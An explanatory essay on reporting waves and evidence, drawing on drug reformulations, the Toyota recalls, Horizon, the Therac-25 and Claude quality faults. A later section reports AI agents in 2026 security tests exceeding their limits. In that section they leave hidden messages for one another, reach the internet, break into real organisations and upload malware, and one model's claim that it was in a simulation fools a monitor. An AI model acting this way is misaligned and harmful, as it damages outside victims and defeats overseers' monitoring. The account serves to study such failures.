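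An average can also hide differences between patients. Up to 5 per cent of the 70,000 patients, or 3,500 people, may have had a stronger or weaker effect from the new tablets. That is more than twice the number of reports. Real changes in dose could therefore account for many of the complaints about weight gain or tiredness, which are symptoms of too little thyroid hormone, but they would not explain well the itchy eyes and rashes that other patients reported.

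Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue instead, in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, that the surge may show the reporting system working better than usual. Patients normally report only a small share of adverse reactions, they say, and the media may have prompted them to report more. On this view, the unusual figure is the 14 reports in 30 years. That seems partly right, since 14 is implausibly few for a drug that so many people took for so long. But some of the patients prompted to report could still have mistakenly blamed the drug for their symptoms.

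In Israel, the reports came before the explanation. After the formula changed in February 2011, health workers began to hear of adverse events, mostly signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, they did not connect these with the tablets because nobody had told them about the change. Hundreds of reports had followed the same change in Denmark and New Zealand, but gaps in passing on that information kept Israel's health ministry from acting in advance. Publicity about the new formula can hardly have prompted the first Israeli reports, although some patients may have noticed that their tablets looked different. The Israeli evidence does not show how many of New Zealand's 1,400 reports were right, but it makes it harder to believe that none were.

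France had a much larger wave in 2017, after another manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a similar drug, Levothyrox. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, or 42 per cent of all those that France collects in a year. Researchers who looked for a pharmacological reason could not find one. Similar waves in different countries could mean that patients reacted to a real difference in the tablets, or that the same unwelcome change made them suspicious each time.

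### Toyota's pedals and Toyota's electronics

Between 2009 and 2011, Toyota recalled vehicles because of two undisputed defects. The accelerator pedal could stick, or a floor mat could trap it. American media covered the recalls heavily, and the number of reported problems and alleged victims then rose sharply, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the recalls at doc.surf.

Many of the complaints suggested a third cause, faulty electronics. In these cars, a computer opened the throttle in response to a signal from the pedal, and drivers suspected that a fault could make the car accelerate by itself. At the request of Congress, the road safety regulator NHTSA investigated for ten months with help from NASA engineers. NHTSA's *Additional Information on Toyota Recalls and Investigations* (2011) reports that NASA found no electronic cause for large throttle openings, and that NHTSA found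 no cause in the vehicles beyond those the recalls already covered. The investigators thought that in some cases drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

Some of the cars did have defects, though these findings are easily misread as showing otherwise. A driver who blamed the electronics for a stuck pedal was wrong about the cause, but the car really had accelerated. Someone who filed a complaint only after seeing the recall on the news may have had a stuck pedal too. According to the same Wikipedia article, some owners kept complaining after mechanics had fixed their recalled cars, and investigators who followed up on this wave of complaints found that some of the repairs were themselves faulty.

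The study also did not prove that the electronics could never fail. A ten-month search that finds no fault makes one less likely, but how much less depends on how good the search was. *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, challenged both agencies' methods and conclusions. Besides the recalls, NHTSA considered rules that would require brakes able to override the accelerator, and event data recorders in every passenger vehicle, according to The Auto Channel (2012). A recorder can show which pedal the driver pressed, so investigators would have had far less to argue about if more of the recalled cars had carried one.

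### How one report becomes five

In each of these cases some reports prompted others, and a simple model shows how much difference that can make. The statistician Alan Hawkes described it in 1971, and seismologists use versions of it for earthquakes, where each shock raises the chance of aftershocks for a while. Applied to reports, it is:

rate of reports now = μ + the sum of φ(time since each earlier report)

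Here μ (mu) is the rate at which people report without having heard of anyone else's report. The function φ (phi) describes how strongly an earlier report still encourages new ones. It might be high on the day a post appears and close to zero two weeks later. Adding up φ over all future time gives n, the average number of further reports that one report directly prompts.

Suppose each report prompts an average of n = 0.8 others. One independent report then leads to 0.8 more in the first round, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the second, and 0.512 in the third. As long as n is below 1, the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on settles at 1/(1 − n). For n = 0.8 that is 1/0.2, or five reports for every independent one, including the original.

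| Further reports that each report prompts (n) | Total reports for each independent one | Share of reports that earlier ones prompted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95% |

As n rises, the total grows slowly at first and then very fast. In the coding agent's ordinary month of 100 reports, 50 might be independent, with n at 0.5. If the agent gets into the news and n rises to 0.75, the same 50 independent reports produce 200 in total, even though the agent hasn't changed and no more people are using it. But the total also reaches 200 if n stays at 0.5 and a faulty update doubles the independent reports to 100. The model therefore doesn't justify dismissing a surge as the effect of publicity. A high n also amplifies the effect of real faults on the total. When n is 0.8, ten extra customers who independently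 notice and report real deletions add 50 reports.

A high n also makes waves last longer. If φ fades exponentially and a prompted report follows its prompt by one day on average, the direct influence of a single report halves in about 17 hours. With n at 0.8, prompted reports prompt others, and the rate of reports from the whole chain takes about three and a half days to halve. The count may therefore stay high for some time after the event that started the wave is over.

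When n is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the wave continues until something lowers n. In Seattle, n seems to have started above 1 and then fallen below it. Reports went from a handful on the evening of 14 April to 242 calls the next day, then 46, then ten. If we crudely assume that each day's reports prompted the next day's, n was far above 1 on the first night and about 0.2 afterwards. The Eltroxin broadcasts also seem to have become less effective, since the third added little to the total. The people most likely to report may have already done so, or the third broadcast may have told viewers little that was new.

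Researchers can estimate n from the timing of reports, because reports that prompt one another arrive in clusters. But reports can also cluster for other reasons. If a faulty update reaches every customer on a Tuesday morning, hundreds of people may report lost files by lunchtime without having read about anyone else's. A model that assumes a steady rate of independent reports will attribute this cluster to influence and overestimate n. Timing is better evidence when the content of the reports supports it, as in New Zealand, where reports rose most for the symptoms mentioned on television.

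The model also doesn't account for whether the reports are true. Five reports that began with one original may be one true account and four mistakes, or five separate failures that customers found because they learned from the first report where to look. A separate calculation, which comes later, covers how much such a collection of reports is worth as evidence.

### Copying and two kinds of cascade

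Copying is the simplest way for one report to lead to another. A stranger who shares the customer's screenshot adds no evidence, because they have observed nothing about the agent themselves. Copies barely distort a count of incidents if software or an editor merges the duplicates.

An information cascade is harder to remove, because everyone in it has some evidence of their own. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain how sensible people can make the same mistake by following one another. Suppose many customers have lost files and decide, one after another, whether the agent was responsible. Each has private evidence, such as when the files disappeared, that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier customers concluded but not the evidence those customers had.

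Suppose the agent did not cause the problem, but the first two customers both have misleading evidence and blame it. The third customer's evidence points to her backup program. She can reasonably infer that the first two had evidence against the agent, and two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she blames the agent as well. The fourth customer is in the same position as the third, since he knows she would have blamed the agent whatever her own evidence was. From then on, everyone blames the agent whatever their own evidence, so even fifty matching verdicts would rest on the evidence of two people.

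If customers rely on their own evidence whenever the two sides balance, the group has a 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent, chance of settling on the wrong answer. That is better than a single customer's 30 per cent error rate, but much worse than the group could do by pooling its evidence. If 51 customers each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong well under 1 per cent of the time.

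Deduplication would not correct this error, because each report comes from a different person with different missing files. But one strong piece of public evidence, such as a command log showing that the agent didn't delete the files, can reverse a cascade, because the people in it are reasoning from what they can see. Even the third customer could have stopped it by posting the time her files vanished along with her conclusion. A reporting form with fields for what disappeared, when it disappeared, and which commands ran is therefore more useful than one with a field only for who was to blame.

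In an availability cascade, repeated coverage of a danger makes examples easy to recall, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of cascade in 1999. They added that once a danger is widely discussed, people who doubt it may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or foolish, which makes coverage and conversation more one-sided than people's private opinions. Campaigners and politicians can speed up the process. During the New Jersey wave, Trump and Senator Richard Blumenthal both called for the drones to be shot down, according to Flying magazine.

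The two kinds of cascade can occur together, but they lead to different mistakes. In an information cascade, people draw a conclusion about a case from other people's conclusions. In an availability cascade, they may be right about every case they have heard of and still greatly overestimate how often such cases happen. Ten well-publicised, true accounts of deleted folders would make the coding agent seem very dangerous to people who never hear about the millions of sessions in which it deleted nothing. To judge the danger, they would need to know how often the agent deletes folders, and a log that settles one case would not help them much.

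### The trouble with "mass hysteria"

Commentators often call episodes like these mass hysteria, but Bartholomew and Goode, who have collected many of them, say that people usually misuse the term. In its medical sense, it means the rapid spread of physical symptoms that have no physical cause. People in Seattle noticed pits in their windshields, but hardly any had symptoms. Bartholomew and Goode prefer "collective delusion", meaning the spontaneous, rapid spread of false or exaggerated beliefs. Even this term applies only if someone has established that the belief was false.

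Bartholomew and Goode suggest that the best-known example of mass hysteria, the panic over Orson Welles's October 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, was mainly a creation of the media. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that the broadcast had excited, frightened or disturbed 1.2 million listeners, but sociologists who re-examined the evidence in the 1980s found little sign that people had fled or armed themselves. In Bartholomew and Goode's view, Cantril's flawed study helped to keep the idea of a panic alive. People have kept repeating the story without checking it, including researchers who study mass delusion. Medalia and Larsen's paper mentions the Martian invasion as a precedent for Seattle, and Frohlich and colleagues compare the New Jersey sightings with it.

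Investigators sometimes justify dismissing a wave of reports by checking each one. In 1956 at least 21 people in and around Taipei reported that a stranger had slashed them with a razor. Police examined the claims individually and judged that five were innocent false reports, seven were self-inflicted cuts, eight were cuts from something other than a razor, and one was pure fantasy. One man had described his attacker's black bag in detail. After a doctor found that a blunt object had made the wound, the man admitted that he couldn't remember what had happened and had assumed he was slashed because everyone was talking about slashings. These findings supported the conclusion that there was no slasher, which the pattern of reports alone could not have done.

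In New Jersey the public had less evidence to judge by. After a classified briefing of nearly three hours, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, still wanted the government to show how it knew that the reported drones were crewed aircraft, Thomas and colleagues report. The official explanation was probably right for most sightings, but residents who heard only the conclusion had to take it on trust. Distrust is one of the conditions in which scares grow, according to *Health Scares* (MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues, 2023).

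The same review defines health scares as publicised threats that later turn out to be unfounded, and its examples include reformulated medicines. That definition may work for historians, but it does not help an official in the middle of a surge, who cannot yet know whether the threat is unfounded. All the features the official can see, such as a sudden rise, heavy coverage and reports that resemble one another, are also present when a real defect becomes public. Complaints about Toyotas rose after the news coverage, for example, and some of the pedals did stick. A wave shows that reports are influencing one another, but there may still be a real problem behind them.

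Officials who dismiss a wave of reports as imaginary can also do harm. In his reply to *Thyroxine*, the New Zealand pharmacist wrote that a government agency had publicly dismissed the Eltroxin complaints as all in patients' minds, and that doctors and pharmacists then repeated the phrase to people who were seriously unwell. He was a party to the dispute, so his account may be biased. But patients who hear that phrase have little reason to report the next problem, and if enough of them stop reporting, the number of reports will fall even if the tablets are unsafe.

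## Real failures that were dismissed or never reported

In several well-documented cases, people kept reporting a real failure while those who received the reports explained them away. Other failures produced no public reports because almost nobody outside the company responsible could see them.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches across Britain. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most of these branches regularly counted their cash and compared it with the sum Horizon calculated they should have, and the Post Office generally made them pay any shortfall. A mistake in Horizon's figure therefore looked like missing money. In 2015, for example, a screen froze in Dalmellington, Scotland, while a sub-postmistress was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key several more times,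 and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, adding £24,000 to her accounts that had never existed.

By then sub-postmasters had been reporting unexplained shortfalls for well over a decade. The Post Office usually concluded that they had stolen the money or kept careless accounts. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* counts about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions, and the Post Office brought most of them itself. According to the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025), some people were liable for only a small sum, while others went to prison. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports from the same inquiry that at least 59 people contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves.

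The Post Office reasoned that if Horizon's figures were right, a shortfall meant money was missing, and the obvious suspect was the sub-postmaster, who had the keys to the safe. Blaming the computer didn't remove suspicion, because a thief might do the same. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing that evidence. Many sub-postmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having this trouble.

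All of this depended on Horizon's figures being right. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, spoke of a "misplaced reliance" on the system's accuracy. He found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, about bugs. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes him as saying that the organisation still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

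Publicity helped expose the failure. In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven sub-postmasters, and others who read them learned that they were not alone. In the end, 555 people sued. In December 2019 the High Court, which had seen Fujitsu's own records of known errors, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. To anyone who looked only at the number of complaints, the years after 2009 would have looked much like a reporting wave.

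To correct the mistake, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in 2024. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear a few people who really had stolen, because they preferred that to making every innocent person wait for a separate appeal.

### The Therac-25

Medical staff and patients met a similar response in the 1980s when they reported burns from the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by the Canadian state company AECL. The machine could treat a tumour with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier models had physical safety locks to prevent this, but AECL left much of that job to software in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts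 six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the operator that the machine had burned her, and was told this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and three days later its engineers said it could not. The second overdose followed within weeks in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch and modified its machines.

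In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red parallel stripes on her hip after treatment, and staff continued to treat her. AECL told the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the stripes. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. But Leveson and Turner record that the Yakima machine had been modified that September in response to the Hamilton overdose.

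In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake, corrected it within a few seconds and started the treatment. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had ordered, so she resumed the treatment, and the patient received a second overdose. The software had not registered her correction because she made it while the machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The displayed dose was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors.

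AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. They suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock, and told the hospital that they knew of no overdoses. After an electrical check found nothing wrong, the machine returned to service on 7 April, and four days later the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, stayed with the operator and repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the error at will. AECL could reproduce it only after Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

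AECL was confident in the machine's safety before the accidents. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and did not justify the figure. The machine had also treated thousands of patients safely, but this record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fault that appears only when an operator makes a particular correction within a few seconds can stay hidden through thousands of treatments.

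Some of the early doubt was reasonable, since patients can react badly to a correct dose of radiation and a single unexplained burn has many possible causes. Doubt was much less reasonable once AECL had heard from several hospitals. Most of those hospitals didn't know about one another's cases, and US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries to the regulator. The Yakima burn remained unexplained until January 1987, when a second patient there developed stripes that matched the slots in a tray under the beam. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete.

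### When users said Claude had got worse

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Such complaints are hard to assess because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. The reports kept increasing, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them.

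| Fault | When | What it did | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | Sent some requests to servers set up for a different version of the Sonnet 4 model | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code | Three models, with no published share of requests |
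| Compiler fault | From late August, with reversals on 4 and 12 September | Sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Confirmed for one model and suspected for two others, with no published share |

The routing error began small and grew when a routine change on 29 August redistributed traffic between servers. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That is far more than 0.8 per cent because each person sends many messages. If every message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once. In practice the chances were not independent, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, its next messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while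 others saw nothing wrong. Their accounts contradicted one another, which made the complaints look like noise.

Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problem. The company says that the tests were noisy, that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. To see how easily noise can hide such a fault, suppose a test has 1,000 questions, Claude normally answers 80 per cent correctly, and a misrouted question is twice as likely to get a wrong answer. With 0.8 per cent of questions misrouted, the expected score falls from 80 to 79.84, while chance alone would typically move it by about 1.3 points. With 16 per cent misrouted, the expected score falls to 76.8, which is easier to notice, but only if the test runs on the affected servers at the time. Anthropic has since said that it will run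 quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it had been hiding the compiler fault. They removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault was then hard to find because it came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for its Opus 3 model after noticing user complaints that fitted the fault.

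Not everyone who complained was right. The routing error affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests made through Google's cloud service, and the other two faults affected none of them. A customer there who thought Claude had deteriorated was probably noticing ordinary variation, perhaps after reading other people's complaints. Anthropic also denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Users who suspected this may have been right about the decline but wrong about its cause, like the Toyota drivers who blamed the electronics for a stuck pedal. But outsiders cannot check the denial, since only Anthropic has the full records.

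Anthropic announced on 12 September in the incident's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the routing error began. Connecting the complaints with their causes took that long even though the company was willing to look and had millions of users giving it feedback.

### Break-ins that no user could have reported

When AI agents broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026, there was no user to notice and complain, as there is when an AI gives someone a poor answer. Only the company running the test and the victims could have noticed the break-ins, and some of the victims did not.

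Hugging Face found the intrusion after its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, picked out a pattern. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. Without OpenAI's admission, the public record might have shown only an attack by unknown criminals using an AI tool.

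OpenAI had earlier opportunities to find the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents first left messages for one another in an internal software store on 12 May and reached the internet through it on 26 May. Neither was supposed to be possible. An internal team observed both behaviours in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue.

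When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading that response did not know about the board or understand its importance. The tests resumed. The agents had built another board by 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert, on 19 July.

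OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. To judge the decision on 27 June fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, because a team that stopped a test at every alert would finish very few tests. The failure in July is harder to excuse, because people in the company already knew about the message board but the information did not reach those who needed it.

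Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations when it searched old records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were instructed to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. Their prompt said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

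| Break-in | Who discovered it | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, though OpenAI identified the agents | July 2026 | 16 July, and OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |
| Three incidents with Claude models | Anthropic, in a search of test records on 23 and 24 July | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| A fourth incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, in August, after its first search had missed it | January 2026 | September |

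Anthropic's first search of its own records for this kind of failure missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of test records in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The earlier figure of one run in 23,500 therefore came from an incomplete search.

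Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later tested this by rerunning Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the package, from points in the middle of the incident with different evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

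The same reasoning could mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new software that checks a model's written reasoning after the event for sabotage or recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that nothing was real also misled the monitor. Other safeguards that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it. As with Horizon, a monitor that relies on the suspect system's own account can clear it by mistake.

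Public knowledge of these events depended heavily on the companies' willingness to search and publish, because outsiders cannot investigate a test they do not know took place. There were some independent checks. Hugging Face had its own logs, METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to its records and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August after its own tests of Mythos 5.

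### What the "tens of thousands" were

In *Scoop*, published by Axios in September 2026, Mills (2026) reported tens of thousands of episodes in which, according to her unnamed sources, a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a restriction, escaping a closed test environment or trying to avoid a monitor.

That is a much broader category than break-ins. It includes successful and failed attempts, in both internal tests and real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm, and Mills does not say how many were.

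The total also depends on the amount of testing. Mills notes that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage of misbehaviour produces a large count. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes.

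On the day the Axios article appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus retold it under the headline *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). "Toll" usually refers to deaths or damage, and "risen" suggests that the episodes were new, but the companies were partly discovering old ones. Marcus told readers that most were not known to have caused harm, and he rightly asked about the rest. "Not known to have caused harm" can mean that somebody checked and found none, or that nobody has checked. For example, in July, two of the organisations that Claude had broken into would not have known of any harm.

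### What the dismissed reports had in common

The dismissed reports about Horizon, the Therac-25 and Claude share several features, but most of these also appear in cases where the reports were wrong, so they are an unreliable way to recognise the next real failure.

| Feature | Where the failure was real | Where the reports were mostly or partly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specific detail | The striped burn in Yakima, and Thai characters in Claude's English answers | The riveted metal and lit windows that one witness saw on Zond IV |
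| Repetition among people not in contact | Therac-25 hospitals in two countries, and sub-postmasters who thought they were alone | Zond IV witnesses, but much less so in Seattle, where the news connected people |
| Records that only one side held | Horizon's error logs and Anthropic's server data | Radar data and classified briefings on the New Jersey drones |
| A belief that the failure could not occur | AECL's view of overdoses and the Post Office's view of Horizon | The scientists' view that coal particles could not pit Seattle's windshields, which was correct |

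Detail alone is weak evidence, as the windows that witnesses reported on Zond IV showed, but it is more useful when someone can test it. Hager's account of the Tyler accident included the exact keystrokes and their speed, so AECL could repeat them and see the machine fail. In Yakima, the stripes on the patient's skin could be compared with the slots in a tray.

Repeated reports are stronger evidence when the people making them have not heard of one another, because they can't have copied each other. But many people can still make the same mistake independently. Anyone can misjudge the distance of a light in a dark sky or get a poor answer from a chatbot by chance, whereas few ordinary causes produce a striped burn. Vague complaints about Claude therefore needed far more repetition before they were strong evidence, and Anthropic waited for it.

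When only one side holds the records, outsiders cannot tell whether its denial is honest. The denial may still be correct, and the officials who had the New Jersey radar data were probably right about most of the sightings. But whoever holds the records often has a reason to prefer one answer. If the Post Office had accepted that Horizon made mistakes, it would have had to reconsider its prosecutions and the money it had collected. Its current chair, Nigel Railton, writes in *We apologise unreservedly* that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

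A strong belief that something cannot happen is sometimes justified, depending on the evidence for it. In Seattle, the evidence was a comparison of old cars with new ones. AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day but typed too slowly to trigger the fault, so they would have found nothing whether or not the machine was safe. Anthropic's quality tests had a similar weakness, because a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests would hardly have changed the score.

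AECL and the Post Office also rejected new reports by saying that nobody else had the problem. The hospitals in Yakima and Tyler were told this, as were many sub-postmasters. Only the organisation receiving the reports could have noticed the repetition, but it judged them one at a time and did not count those it had rejected, so each new report looked like the first. A list of rejected reports, with the time, place and symptoms of each, would have revealed the pattern much earlier.

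## What one report, or fifty, can prove

AECL and the Post Office gave each new report almost no weight. Many people who shared screenshots from Moltbook took theirs as proof. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a report should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20 per cent. The prior odds are the odds before considering the report, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the incident was real than if it was not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which take the report into account.

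### Why most reports of a rare failure can be false

Suppose, as an invented example, that customers run the coding agent in a million sessions. It deletes the wrong files in 100 of them, and customers report 20 of those failures. Nothing goes wrong in the other sessions, but one in 5,000 still leads to a mistaken report, which makes about 200. (These customers are much quicker to blame the agent than the ones in the earlier example.)

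The prior odds that a given session contained a failure are about 1 to 10,000. Sessions with a failure lead to a report 20 per cent of the time, and sessions without a failure do so 0.02 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. A report therefore raises the odds of a failure to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since a million sessions would produce about 220 reports, of which 20 would be true.

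A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence. The report makes a failure about 900 times as probable as it was before. But the report is still probably wrong, because the agent failed in far fewer sessions than those in which a customer could have made a mistake.

Now suppose the agent gets into the news. Mistaken reports rise fivefold, and customers report three times as many of the real failures.

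| | Before publicity | After publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures that customers report | 20 | 60 |
| False reports | 200 | 1,000 |
| All reports | 220 | 1,060 |
| Share of reports that are true | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of one report | 1,000 | 600 |

The agent is exactly as dangerous as before, and the average report is less reliable, but a company that checks every report will now find 60 failures instead of 20. It has to check about 18 reports to find each failure, compared with 11 before the publicity. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how bad the failures are.

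The number of reports is poor evidence that the failure exists. If the agent never deleted the wrong files, customers would still send about 200 mistaken reports in the ordinary month, and chance alone would typically move that figure by about 14, so a total of 220 would not look unusual. Checking even some of the reports is far more informative. If 9 per cent are true, an investigator who picks 50 at random and can determine whether each is true has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one real failure.

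### What a screenshot or a log adds

Further evidence about the same session multiplies the odds again. Each calculation in the table starts from 9 per cent, the probability after the customer's report.

| Evidence that the agent deleted the folder | Further likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the customer's claim | 1 | 9% |
| A screenshot of the agent apologising | 2 | 17% |
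| A link to the shared conversation, where the agent announces the deletion before the customer complains | 10 | 50% |
| A reproduction, in which the agent deletes the folder again from the same starting point | 20 | 67% |
| The company's log, with a delete command for that folder at that time | 1,000 | 99% |

The ratios from 2 to 1,000 are judgements, and a reasonable person could make most of them several times larger or smaller. To measure them, researchers would need a few hundred reports that investigators had already found to be true or false, and could then count how often each kind of evidence appeared in each group. The order of the ratios is easier to defend than their sizes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also rank a shared conversation above a screenshot, and a screenshot of an apology deserves a low ratio because models apologise for things they have not done.

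The likelihood ratio depends on the claim as well as the kind of evidence. When users complained that Claude was putting Thai characters into English answers, a link to the conversation would have been close to proof, because the characters would be visible in the text. Even a perfect command log may have a ratio close to 1 for the claim that an agent meant to do harm, since the same command could be a mistake or sabotage.

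The reproduction scores lower than the log because it shows what the agent can do rather than exactly what it did that day. A failed attempt to reproduce an incident may provide no evidence either way. AECL's engineers, for example, typed too slowly to trigger the Therac-25's fault, so their failure to reproduce it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind.

Logs can also clear an agent. If the company's system records 99 per cent of deletions, a log with no delete command has a likelihood ratio of about 1/100, and the probability that the agent was responsible falls from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This works only if the log does not depend on the component under suspicion, which is why Horizon's own figures could not show that Horizon was free of faults.

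Multiplying all the ratios in the table would overstate the strength of the evidence. Once the company has produced the log, the screenshot adds almost nothing, because both record the same event.

### Fifty reports that count as five

The same overcounting can happen when many people report one fault. Suppose 50 customers say that a new update makes the agent delete photographs, and each report is twice as likely if the update has this fault as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the combined ratio is 2 to the 50th power, or about a quadrillion, which would outweigh almost any doubt. If 49 of them are copies of the first, the combined ratio is still 2.

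Most waves fall somewhere in between, as in the cascades described earlier, where each person has some evidence but has also heard other people's conclusions. A rough guide to what such reports are worth is:

effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Reports that agree because the fault is real do not raise ρ.

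The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of n independent measurements has 1/n of the variance (a measure of random scatter) of a single measurement, because errors in different directions cancel. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out that shared errors, which do not cancel, multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and that the effective number is how many independent measurements would give an average with the same variance.

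| Reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1 |
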